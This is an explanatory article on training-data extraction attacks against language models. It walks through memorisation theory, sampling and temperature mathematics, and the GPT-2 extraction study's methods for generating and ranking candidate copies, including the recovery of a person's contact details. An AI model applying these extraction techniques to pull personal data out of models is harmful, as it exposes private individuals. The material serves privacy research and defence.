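# Extracting memorised training data from language models with near-empty prompts

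## Language models, memorisation and extraction

Training data extraction means recovering passages of a language model's training data from the text the model produces. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use those probabilities to generate text. Developers train it by fitting it to an enormous body of existing writing, such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Most of the text it then produces is newly worded, but some is copied, occasionally word for word, from a training document.

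One such copy came from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, reported that the prompt "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg...", which contained no person's name or number, led GPT-2 to write out a particular person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the full study of the attack, also list a fax number and confirm that every detail was accurate. The person had shared the details publicly online as the contact for a software project, and later gave the researchers permission to use the case. But GPT-2 reproduced them outside that context, and a model trained on private email could reproduce details that had never been public.

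### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. After "The dog barked at the", to borrow an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon". The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

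P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, to give real documents a high probability. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means that it gave every token probability 1.

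Carlini and colleagues observe that a model would fully minimise this loss by memorising which token follows each prefix in the training set. Nothing in the formula separates learning a rule of grammar from memorising a phone number, since both lower the loss.

To generate text, software draws one token from the model's predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next draw. After "Harry" the draw may give "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another, although the model's parameters stay the same. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same output every time. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which makes the output more varied, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them.

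The first step of the loop has no earlier text to work from, so developers supply a start token, a special token that marks the beginning of a document (some models use the separator between documents for this). Given only the start token, the model generates a document without any text from the user. This is prompt-free sampling, which papers also call unconditional generation.

The description so far applies to a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token. A chat model is a base model that has also had post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make it answer questions and follow instructions. Hugging Face explains in *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such models, that both kinds of model continue a sequence of tokens, and that control tokens mark whose turn it is in a conversation. The model receives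 the whole conversation as one sequence, and the arrangement of the control tokens is called the chat template. The distinction between base and chat models is somewhat blurred in practice. Lemley and Cooper point out that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B underwent some post-training even in the version that is not a chatbot.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership

In the technical sense, a language model has memorised a training sequence when it gives the sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains. Any competent model of English will complete "Mary had a little" with "lamb", which proves little about any single document. Carlini imagines a training document that repeats "Mary had a little wombat" many times. The model might then predict "wombat", which would count as memorisation because only that document could explain it. The term describes the model's probabilities and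 implies nothing about human-like remembering.

Extraction is getting the model to output a memorised training sequence. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" for copying that nobody was trying to provoke. For example, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training example among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI published to show what GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could write.

Membership inference is the narrower task of deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a text one already has was in the training data. An extraction attack can use it as a second stage, because after generating many samples the attacker has to pick out the ones that came from the training data.

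A definition of memorisation should distinguish harmless copying from harmful copying. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if there is some prefix after which the string is the model's most likely continuation. Nobody can compute the most likely continuation for long strings, so in practice researchers use an ordinary decoding method instead. Carlini and colleagues call an extractable string k-eidetic memorised if it appears in at most k training documents. The spelling of a common word is extractable, but it has a huge k and is harmless. Memorising a private person's phone number with k = 1 is more serious. Because k counts documents, a string that one web page repeats a hundred times still has k = 1.

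The definition is too broad, as its inventors admit. A model that can follow the instruction "repeat the following sentence" will output any string it is given, so every string counts as extractable. They dealt with this by using only short prefixes. A near-empty prompt, meaning an input that contains none of the text sought, avoids the problem entirely because the model has nothing to copy.

Membership in the training data, memorisation and extraction are distinct. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a model can only memorise what was in its training data, so a successful extraction also establishes membership. This inference first requires a calibrated comparison with text the model never saw, to rule out that the passage was merely predictable. Membership alone does not show that a passage was memorised or can be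 extracted.

Failing to extract a book from a model does not show that the book was absent from its training data. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was certainly in the training data of Meta's Llama models, but when Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences, trying prompts of several lengths, they got no near-verbatim passage of the book. The output did name James Stark and Sandman Slim, characters the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had retained some information about the book. However, the names could have come from reviews and summaries as easily as from the novel itself.

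A model can also memorise a passage that is impractical to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found evidence that the same Llama model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For the memorised passages that are hardest to extract, the expected number of attempts is about 3 × 10²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. They therefore propose reserving "extractable" for text that a realistic number of attempts can produce. On their account, a failed extraction is not evidence that a text was absent from training.

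Membership inference can succeed on texts that are impractical to extract. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a 140-million-parameter model on about 7 million web texts and scored texts with one of the strongest known membership tests, which compares the model with 128 others trained on different selections of the data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training set. The researchers then calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the next 50. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small and saw each text only once, so the numbers would be different for a large model.

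### What the searcher has to know beforehand

The oldest systematic way of looking for memorised text starts from a secret whose form the searcher already knows. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Secret Sharer*, which appeared at a security conference in 2019 and was the forerunner of the GPT-2 study. They added the single sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model completed the number correctly, even with greedy decoding.

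To measure the effect they planted random strings, which they called canaries, and compared each with all the strings that might have stood in its place. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". Out of a billion possible nine-digit endings, the model gave this one the highest probability, about fifteen times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Their measure, exposure, turns the canary's rank into bits:

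exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary ranked first among a billion candidates scores about 30, and the median candidate scores 1. The score compares candidates with each other because raw probability is a misleading measure of memorisation. A model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple" even if only the latter was in its training data.

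This method needs a lot of prior knowledge, as the same canary shows. Immediately after "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, but the canary begins with 2, so a casual user who let the model continue would have missed it. The researchers could find such strings because they knew the format and could search the possible completions, using an algorithm that follows the most probable branches first. With it they recovered three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, so the effect also occurs with secrets that were not planted.

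In a prefix attack, the searcher gives the model the real beginning of a document and checks whether it continues with the real text. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B generate a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. This is the natural test for a publisher who suspects that a model contains a particular title. It is no use for finding out what else the model contains, because the searcher must already have part of each document tested.

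A searcher using a near-empty prompt does not need to know any of the memorised text, but cannot target a particular passage. Most of what the model generates is original, so someone has to sort the copies from the rest. Carlini and colleagues said explicitly that they were extracting indiscriminately, to learn what GPT-2 had memorised in general. Later researchers have studied prompts between a near-empty prompt and a real prefix. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares five kinds of prompt, ranging from unconditional generation through a minimal cue, generic prompts and specific prompts to a real prefix.

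### Why a small gap between training and test loss is no protection

Before 2020, many people thought such a search would find nothing, because large language models hardly overfit. A model overfits when it does markedly better on its training data than on fresh text. Overfitting is sufficient for leaking private data, and many earlier privacy attacks exploited it. Developers of large language models remove duplicate documents and often go through the data only once, and the training loss ends up close to the loss on text held back from training. For GPT-2 the difference was about 10%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the US patent office in 2020 that copying from any given work was likely to be "at most, *de minimis*".

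The argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. It also relies on average loss, which can hide memorised documents. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 per token on ordinary text, whether or not that text was in training, but has memorised one training document in ten thousand so completely that its loss on that document is zero. The average training loss falls only from 3 to 2.9997, too small a difference to notice. Yet in a training set of ten million documents, the model could recite a thousand. Carlini and colleagues answered that training examples do not have noticeably lower losses on average, but that certain worst-case examples do. Their attack extracted these worst-case examples from GPT-2.

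*The Secret Sharer* had already given evidence against a close link between overfitting and memorisation. Carlini and colleagues deliberately trained a model for too long and tracked a canary's exposure. Exposure rose while the model was still improving on unseen text and peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when test loss was lowest. It rose no further once the model began to overfit. In a related run, the canary was already eight times as likely as a random alternative after a single pass. Early stopping, the standard remedy for overfitting, would therefore have come too late to prevent memorisation.

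GPT-2 is an imperfect counterexample to the old belief, because OpenAI trained it for about twelve passes over its data, while many large models get one. Still, its average gap was low, and this did not predict the leak. Carlini and colleagues left open the question of why particular examples end up with such low losses, but Carlini offers part of an explanation for the personal details. Many of them appeared in only one training document, and in most of those cases the document repeated them several times.

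## Why a start token alone can produce training text

A model's loss on a document is computed from the probability that plain sampling after the start token will produce exactly that document. The model is therefore abnormally likely to generate, unprompted, the few training documents on which its loss is abnormally low.

### Drawing a whole document one token at a time

With the start token included, the chain rule of probability reads:

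P(x₁, …, xₙ | start) = P(x₁ | start) × P(x₂ | start, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | start, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The generation loop samples one token for each factor on the right-hand side, from left to right, so the chance that a run produces exactly this text is the model's probability for the whole text. If the last token is the end-of-document marker, the loop has also sampled the document's length. Over many runs, the outputs have the same frequencies as whole documents drawn from the model's estimate of its training distribution, even though each step chooses only one token.

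For example, suppose the training set consists of three documents: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a dog ran". A model that fits them perfectly gives "the" a probability of 2/3 after the start token, then "cat" a probability of 1, then "sat" a probability of 1/2. The probability of writing "the cat sat" is the product, 1/3, which is that document's share of the training set. These probabilities give the lowest average loss, so training pushes the model towards them, and a model that reached them would write only training documents.

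Real models don't fit their training data nearly that closely. They also give some probability to "a cat sat" and countless other texts that nobody wrote. Since all the probabilities must sum to 1, this leaves less for the training documents, and most of them end up with almost none. A memorised document is one that has kept an unusually large part of its share.

A sample from a language model need not be the model's most probable text. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence contains about ten tails. Similarly, a typical sample from a language model contains many tokens that were not the most probable at their step.

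Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, does not reliably find the most probable text either. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a training document, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 of the next 50. The model ranked the true next token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the document's text. The real continuation was still more probable as a whole than the greedy output, and top-k sampling with k = 40 would produce it 16.2% of the time. The advantage of sampling also held across 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, where greedy decoding with the smaller Pythia 2.8B recovered 1.3% of the continuations, while repeated sampling could eventually reach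 9.04%.

### How the start token comes to mean that a document begins

The start token has no built-in meaning. The model learns one from whatever follows the token in training, which depends on how the developers divide their text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe the classic arrangement, which they used for GPT-3. They packed documents one after another into windows of 2,048 tokens, put an end-of-text token between neighbours, and let the model look back across the boundary. The token was meant to let the model infer that the text before it was unrelated. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) follows the same pattern and specifies that the windows are cut at fixed distances along the stream, so a cut can fall anywhere in a document.

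Just after the separator, the previous document is still in the context window but doesn't help the model predict the next token. The model can at best learn how documents begin in general, such as how often they start with "The", a date or a line of code. Training gives it many examples of this. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, lists median document lengths of 244 to 614 tokens for seven public web corpora and says most training still uses a window of 8,192 tokens. That window fits 13 to 33 documents of median length, though long documents reduce the actual number.

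When someone samples from the model, the separator comes first, with nothing before it. GPT-3-style training rarely presents this situation, because a window cut at a fixed length starts with a separator only by chance. Sampling still works, presumably because the model has learned to ignore whatever precedes a separator. Intra-document masking, a newer technique described in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025), removes the mismatch by letting each token attend only to earlier tokens in its own document. The model therefore processes every document as if it came first in the window.

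Fixed cuts also produce many windows that begin mid-document, without a start token. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) warns that NeMo, a widely used training framework, can create such windows, and that Google's Gemma models perform much worse when the start token is missing. Barbero and colleagues tested models of about 120 million parameters. When every training window had begun with a start token, omitting it at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and the perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. These models had come to rely on the token as a default target for their attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The loss hardly changed for models trained without a fixed token in that position. A near-empty prompt therefore has to include the start token if the model relies on it.

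In the fixed-token design, however, the start token marks the beginning of a window, which may fall in the middle of a sentence. Prompt-free samples from this model should therefore often begin in the middle of a document too.

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, faced a related problem when they prepared the data for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They cut their documents into crops of up to 30,720 bytes, or roughly 7,000 tokens. If they had chosen each crop's starting point uniformly, the model would almost never have seen a document's first token. They therefore let the starting point fall up to a quarter of a crop before the document began, and in those cases started the crop at the document's first byte. Under this rule, any document shorter than 7,680 bytes, or about 1,800 tokens, always appears from its beginning, and the average web page,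 news story or encyclopaedia article in the collection was shorter than that. The average book had 120,000 tokens, so only about 1.5% of the crops from such a book start at its first page. Every crop received a start token, so for Gopher the token marked either the beginning of a short document or a piece of a book, probably from the middle.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) proposes fitting whole documents into windows and cutting only those longer than a window. Whichever method developers choose, most short web documents start right after a start token or a separator, and prompt-free sampling reaches these documents most directly.

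### Entering a passage and staying on it

A memorised passage may sit anywhere in a document. To reproduce it, the model must first write something that leads into the passage and then write all of its tokens without a slip. Call the passage z, and let c stand for any text that the model might write before it. The expected number of times that z appears in a sample is:

Σ P(c | start) × P(z | start, c), summed over every possible c

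Almost every c contributes nothing, because the passage would be a wildly improbable continuation of it. The sum comes from the few contexts in which the passage is likely, so it behaves like a product of two factors:

chance of a copy ≈ chance of entering the passage × chance of staying on it

The boundary between entering a memorised text and staying in it is a matter of convenience. With the MIT licence, a legal notice found in a great deal of software, a model has entered the text once it has written "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge", and staying means continuing to the end.

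The chance that a model reproduces a whole memorised passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so small differences in those probabilities change it greatly. If every token of a 50-token passage has probability 0.98, the model reproduces the passage 36% of the time. If every token has probability 0.90, it does so 0.5% of the time.

| Probability of each token | Chance of completing 50 tokens | Chance of completing 256 tokens |
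|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.0002% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 2 in a trillion |

Copying a long passage verbatim requires next-token probabilities very close to 1. The probabilities are much lower in ordinary prose because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways, so a long verbatim match is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a short one.

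The GPT-2 study shows that the two factors are separate. The model reached memorised text by luck, but once there it was very likely to continue it. In one version of their attack, Carlini and colleagues began each sample with a few tokens of web text and found 273 memorised samples. None of the 273 came back reliably when they reused the same openings, but nearly all came back with high probability when they supplied everything up to the start of the memorised text.

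How well a model stays on a passage also depends on the preceding text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued π correctly for 25 digits when prompted with "3.14159" and for 799 digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". GPT-2 had evidently memorised the digits, and the two extra words made them far easier to extract.

A prefix attack supplies the opening of a memorised text, so the model only has to continue it. In prompt-free sampling, the model must generate the opening as well. A text that it recites perfectly when given the first line may therefore still be very unlikely to appear when sampling from the start token alone.

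### What top-k and temperature do to a memorised passage

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and scales up their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the cut removes 5% of the probability at each step but never removes a token of the passage. The probability of each token in the passage is then divided by 0.95, which makes a 50-token passage (1/0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 13 times more likely. If each token had a probability of 0.90 before the cut, the chance of completing the passage rises from 0.5% to 6.7%.

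A passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.98 cannot gain that much, because other tokens share only 2% of the probability at each step. Even if truncation removed all of that 2%, the chance of completing the passage would rise from 36% to 100%, a factor of 2.7. Truncation therefore helps most with passages that the model has partly memorised.

A drawback of top-k sampling is that it limits how a sample can begin. Documents begin in thousands of ways, but k = 40 allows only forty different first tokens. If a document's first token ranks forty-first, no sample can start with that document, however well the model has memorised it. A token ranked below fortieth in the middle of a passage also makes a complete copy impossible. Carlini and colleagues noticed that top-k sampling from the start token yields only texts that are likely from beginning to end, so the same or similar texts keep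 recurring.

Temperature also affects the two factors in opposite ways. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a passage token has probability 0.98 and, for simplicity, a single rival has 0.02, giving odds of 49 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to their square root, 7 to 1, and the token's probability drops to 0.875. The model then produces fifty such tokens in a row only 0.13% of the time, compared with 36% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds rise to 2,401 to 1, and the model produces the passage 98% of the time. Assuming a single rival makes the 0.13% figure too high, because raising the temperature increases the combined probability of many small rivals more than that of one large rival.

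A constant low temperature helps keep the model on a memorised text, but it also narrows the choice of first token, so the samples become similar. A constant high temperature varies the openings but then makes the model "randomly step off the path" of a memorised text, as Carlini and colleagues put it. They therefore started each sample at a high temperature and lowered it as the sample went on.

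### How many samples it takes

If a text has probability p of appearing in one sample, the probability that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number of appearances is np. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by brute force. They took 250 Wikipedia passages from Pythia's training data, generated 1,000 continuations for each with Pythia 6.9B, and found that the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. For the passage with a 16.2% chance, 17 attempts are enough to be 95% sure of seeing it.

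The formula is easiest to apply to an idealised model that produces each training document in proportion to its share of the training set, like the model of the three documents about cats and dogs. If a text makes up 1 in 100,000 documents, 200,000 samples should contain it twice on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 86%. A text found in only one of 8 million documents would appear an average of 0.025 times in the same number of samples. A searcher would need about 5.5 million samples for an even chance of seeing it.

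Some texts make up a much larger share of web data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word English sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. Rae and colleagues report that C4 contains 361 million documents. If each repetition was in a different document, an idealised model would produce that sentence about once in 6,000 samples, or 33 times in 200,000.

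Sampling from a start token is unlikely to produce one particular rare text, but it can produce some rare texts because many small chances add up. Suppose a model has memorised 8,000 of its 8 million training documents word for word, reproduces each of them in one sample per 8 million on average, and writes new text the rest of the time. Any one of the 8,000 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 200,000 samples. But about one sample in 1,000 is a copy of one of them, so the samples contain about 200 copies.

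### Why ten copies count for more than ten

In the idealised model, a text with ten copies in the training data is generated ten times as often as a text with one. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested whether this holds for real models. They counted how often each sequence, typically 100 characters long, occurred in a model's training data and in text the model generated without a prompt. They then scaled the second count to what it would be if the generated text were as large as the training set.

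On that scale, if a model generates sequences in proportion to their frequency in the training data, a sequence that occurs d times in the data should occur d times in the output. Kandpal and his co-authors call this perfect memorisation and use it as their baseline. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with a slope of 1.

All the tested models gave steeper curves than the baseline. A sequence with ten copies came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, where the baseline predicts ten times. Over that range, generation grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. Sequences that occurred only once were very rare in the output, far below the baseline. The curves stayed steep across changes in sequence length, model size, the value of k, temperature and the number of passes through the data.

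Overall, about one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans that the models generated was copied from the training data. Lee and colleagues, who measured copying differently, found that over 1% of unprompted output was verbatim training text. Heavily duplicated text is greatly over-represented among the copies.

The two factors suggest why the curve is so steep. More copies of a passage mean more documents that lead into it, which should raise the chance of entering it about in proportion. They also mean more training on each of its tokens, which raises the chance of staying in it. If entry accounts for a factor of 10, staying has to account for the remaining factor of 100. A hundred characters of English are about 25 tokens, so raising the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.96 would be almost enough, since it makes completing all 25 about 95 times as likely. Nobody has measured the two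 contributions separately, so this is only a plausible reading of the curve. Hayes and colleagues provide some support for the effect on staying. They gave Pythia the text that precedes phone numbers repeated in its training data, which removed the need for entry, and found that the model was more likely to produce a number the more often it occurred.

The kind of text that people copy may also contribute. Texts copied ten or a thousand times disproportionately include licences, cookie notices, menus and other formulaic text that is easy to predict even without repetition. Comparing naturally occurring duplicates therefore cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text. Predictability seems unlikely to account for most of a thousandfold difference, but the exact exponent should not be taken as a law.

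The finding suggests that the earlier estimate is too high for very rare text. Suppose a text with ten copies among 8 million documents appears at its proportional rate, an average of 0.25 times in 200,000 samples. On the measured curve, a text with one copy would then appear an average of 0.00025 times instead of 0.025, so a searcher would need about 4,000 sets of 200,000 samples to expect to see it once. This is compatible with the fact that researchers recovered strings from GPT-2 that appeared in only one training document, because the curve counts occurrences, not documents. Carlini and colleagues list nine such random strings, each repeated between 10 and 311 times within its document.

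### High probability without copying

Memorised passages have high probability, but so do many texts that the model has not copied from anywhere. The most common are repetitive loops. Once a sample contains "I love you. I love you. I love you.", the model can easily predict the next repetition from the sample itself, without drawing on any training document. Each repetition makes the next more likely, and the probability of continuing the loop approaches 1. When Carlini and colleagues ranked GPT-2's samples by probability alone, most of the false positives contained repeated strings like this. GPT-2 also assigned very high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order. It may in some sense have memorised this sequence, but from so many documents that the output reveals nothing about any particular one.

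Common phrases cause trouble on a smaller scale. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from the training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages from articles written after the training data ended, which the model cannot have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. When the test required 50 matching tokens instead of ten, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which contained older text that the model had probably seen after all.

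## The attack on GPT-2

To attack GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated a very large number of samples from the model, then ranked them so that probable copies of training text came first. The researchers worked at Google, Apple, OpenAI and four American universities. They released the study in December 2020, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

The attack on GPT-2 assumes someone who can send the model any input and learn the probability it gives to any text, but who cannot inspect its parameters or internal workings. Generating samples requires only the model's output, while ranking them also requires the probabilities.

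GPT-2 was an ethical choice for the experiment because attacking it would reveal no secrets. The model was public, and its training text came from public web pages. It was also a good scientific choice because OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not tune the attack to it, even by accident. OpenAI had built the dataset by following links posted on Reddit, extracting the text from the pages and removing duplicate documents, which left 40 gigabytes. This did not remove strings repeated many times within a single page, and many of the most sensitive finds were such strings.

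### The baseline

In the simplest version of the attack, the researchers gave the largest GPT-2 model only the start token. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using top-k sampling with k = 40, and sorted them by perplexity. Then they read the samples with the lowest perplexity.

The memorised samples included the full text of the MIT licence and of the user guidelines for Vaughn Live, a video streaming site, as well as Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. The start token and a simple sort were therefore enough to recover training text, but only text that had probably appeared many times in the training data. The MIT licence, for example, occurs there thousands of times. The baseline found nothing that was k-eidetic memorised for a small k.

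This attack had two faults. The samples were too similar, because top-k sampling from the start token favours texts that are probable from their first word. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the same Vaughn Live guidelines. The ranking was also poor, because repetitive loops tend to have low perplexity, as memorised text does. The researchers later inspected 100 of the best-ranked samples and found memorised text in only nine.

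### Two ways to vary the openings

To make the samples more varied, the researchers first tried lowering the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens of each sample, still using only the start token as the prompt. At a temperature of 10, a token that would normally be a million times more likely than another is only about four times more likely, so the first few words are close to random. The researchers generated the remaining 236 tokens at the normal temperature of 1, so the model could continue a memorised passage if the opening had led it to one.

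The other method prompted GPT-2 with text from the web. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, removed code and repeated lines, and kept 50 megabytes of text. For each sample, they drew a random snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from this text and had GPT-2 continue it with top-k sampling.

A random snippet is not an empty prompt, but it is a near-empty one, because it normally contains none of the text that the model goes on to copy. It does influence what kind of document the model writes, and a few tokens from a server log can lead it to text that it would hardly ever produce from the start token alone. The "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg..." prompt, which led GPT-2 to output a person's contact details, also contained words, so that case was not prompt-free sampling either.

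A snippet could also come from a page in GPT-2's own training data, which would turn the method into a small prefix attack. The researchers chose Common Crawl partly to make this unlikely, since OpenAI had collected its pages differently. They accepted that some overlap was possible but thought it rare, and a snippet of at most ten tokens would reveal little. The same snippets also did not reliably reproduce the same copies, which suggests that few worked as real prefixes.

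### Six ways to rank the samples

The researchers tried six scores for deciding which samples were probably copies. L(x) is the model's average loss per token on a sample x, so the perplexity is exp(L(x)). The subscripts XL, Medium and Small refer to the versions of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, about 340 million and about 120 million parameters. Z(x) is the size of the sample in bits after compression with zlib, a widely used compression program.

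| Score | Formula | Most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(L_XL(x)) | lowest |
| Small | L_Small(x) / L_XL(x) | highest |
| Medium | L_Medium(x) / L_XL(x) | highest |
| zlib | Z(x) / L_XL(x) | highest |
| Lowercase | exp(L_XL(x in lower case)) / exp(L_XL(x)) | highest |
| Window | lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens in x | lowest |

Four of the six compare the large model's loss with some other measure of how predictable the text is. Text that is predictable for an ordinary reason, such as repetition, should score low on both, while a memorised copy should score low only on the large model's loss.

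Zlib shortens a text by replacing each repeated stretch with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. It has no knowledge of English and no memory of other documents. The following figures are made up, but of a realistic size for samples of 256 tokens:

| Sample | Average loss, L | Compressed size, Z | Z / L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you. I love you. ..." | 0.1 | 200 bits | 2,000 |
| A memorised news story | 0.1 | 4,800 bits | 48,000 |
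| Newly written prose | 3 | 4,800 bits | 1,600 |

The zlib score can separate the loop from the memorised news story, but perplexity cannot, because both texts have a perplexity of about 1.1, against 20 for the new prose. After the first "I love you.", the compressor needs only a few pointers to encode the rest of the loop, so the loop's score falls almost to the level of ordinary prose. The news story doesn't repeat itself, so it compresses less well and scores 24 times as high.

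The zlib score, however, ranks the MIT licence as highly as a memorised passage from a single obscure page, because the licence also has a low loss and compresses no better than other prose. The Small and Medium scores are better at discounting such text. The licence appears thousands of times in a small model's training data too, so the small model predicts it well and the ratio of its loss to the large model's stays close to 1. But a small model has less capacity to memorise a string from one page. If its loss on such a string is 2 and the large model's is 0.1, the ratio is 20. In *Model Extraction Attacks and Memorization in Machine Learning*, a set of class notes from Northeastern University, Abascal and Chaudhari (2021) state that the samples to suspect are those with the highest ratio.

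A smaller model is an imperfect comparison because it is also worse at predicting text in general. Carlini describes the principle with a second model that is "equally accurate". The researchers considered training such a model on separate data, so that it would be unlikely to have memorised the same rare strings, but for the experiment they used smaller versions of GPT-2, which already existed.

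The lowercase score is the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on a lowercased sample to its perplexity on the original, so it needs no second model. Lowercasing a memorised list of headlines raises the perplexity sharply, because GPT-2's prediction of the list depends on its exact capitalisation. A loop such as "I love you. I love you." is just as repetitive in lowercase, so its score stays near 1. Text that has no capitals to begin with scores exactly 1 whether or not GPT-2 has memorised it, so the method cannot detect memorised text of this kind.

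The window score is used to find short memorised passages inside longer samples. Suppose 50 tokens of a sample come from a memorised passage and have an average loss of 0.1, while the other 206 are new and have an average loss of 3. The perplexity of the whole sample is about 11, which is unremarkable, but the perplexity of the best window is 1.1.

### Choosing and checking the candidates

The researchers combined three ways of generating samples with six ways of ranking them. For each of the 18 combinations, they picked 100 samples from the 1,000 with the best scores, or 1,800 in all. They favoured the top of each ranking, taking all of the first ten samples, about a third of the first hundred, and 50 from the first 250. They also skipped near-duplicates, meaning samples that shared at least half of their three-word sequences with another sample. Without this rule, the Vaughn Live guidelines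 could have filled many of the places.

One of four authors then examined each sample and searched for parts of it on Google. A sample counted as memorised if a "non-trivial substring" of it exactly matched text on a web page, even if the rest did not. The researchers set no minimum length for the match and relied on the examiner's judgement.

A web page that matches a sample may not have been in GPT-2's training data, so the researchers sent the samples they believed to be memorised to GPT-2's developers, who searched the original dataset. The developers confirmed a passage if all of its 3-grams, or runs of three consecutive units, occurred close together in the data. This looser test allowed for differences in how software had split the text into tokens. To get the study's exact counts, the developers searched the entire dataset again for the exact string.

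The second check removed false positives but could not recover copies that the first had missed, because OpenAI searched only for passages the examiners had flagged. Several generated web addresses, for example, led to live pages, but the examiners could not find a possible training source for them, so they did not count them. They also decoded a long, apparently random string of characters into what looked like the file path of an image on a website, but never found its source.

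Neither check measured how predictable a passage was. Cooper and colleagues later argued that a claim of extraction also needs a comparison with similar text the model never saw. This objection would apply to a few of the finds, such as the ten lists of numbers, which included the Fibonacci sequence and integers counting upwards.

### How often each combination found a copy

Each cell in the main part of this table gives the number of memorised samples among the 100 that the researchers inspected for that combination.

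| Score | Start token, top-k | Start token, falling temperature | Web-text prompt, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Distinct memorised samples | 191 | 140 | 273 |

The cells add up to 734, but some samples were selected by more than one score. Counting each sample once gives 604, about a third of the 1,800 candidates.

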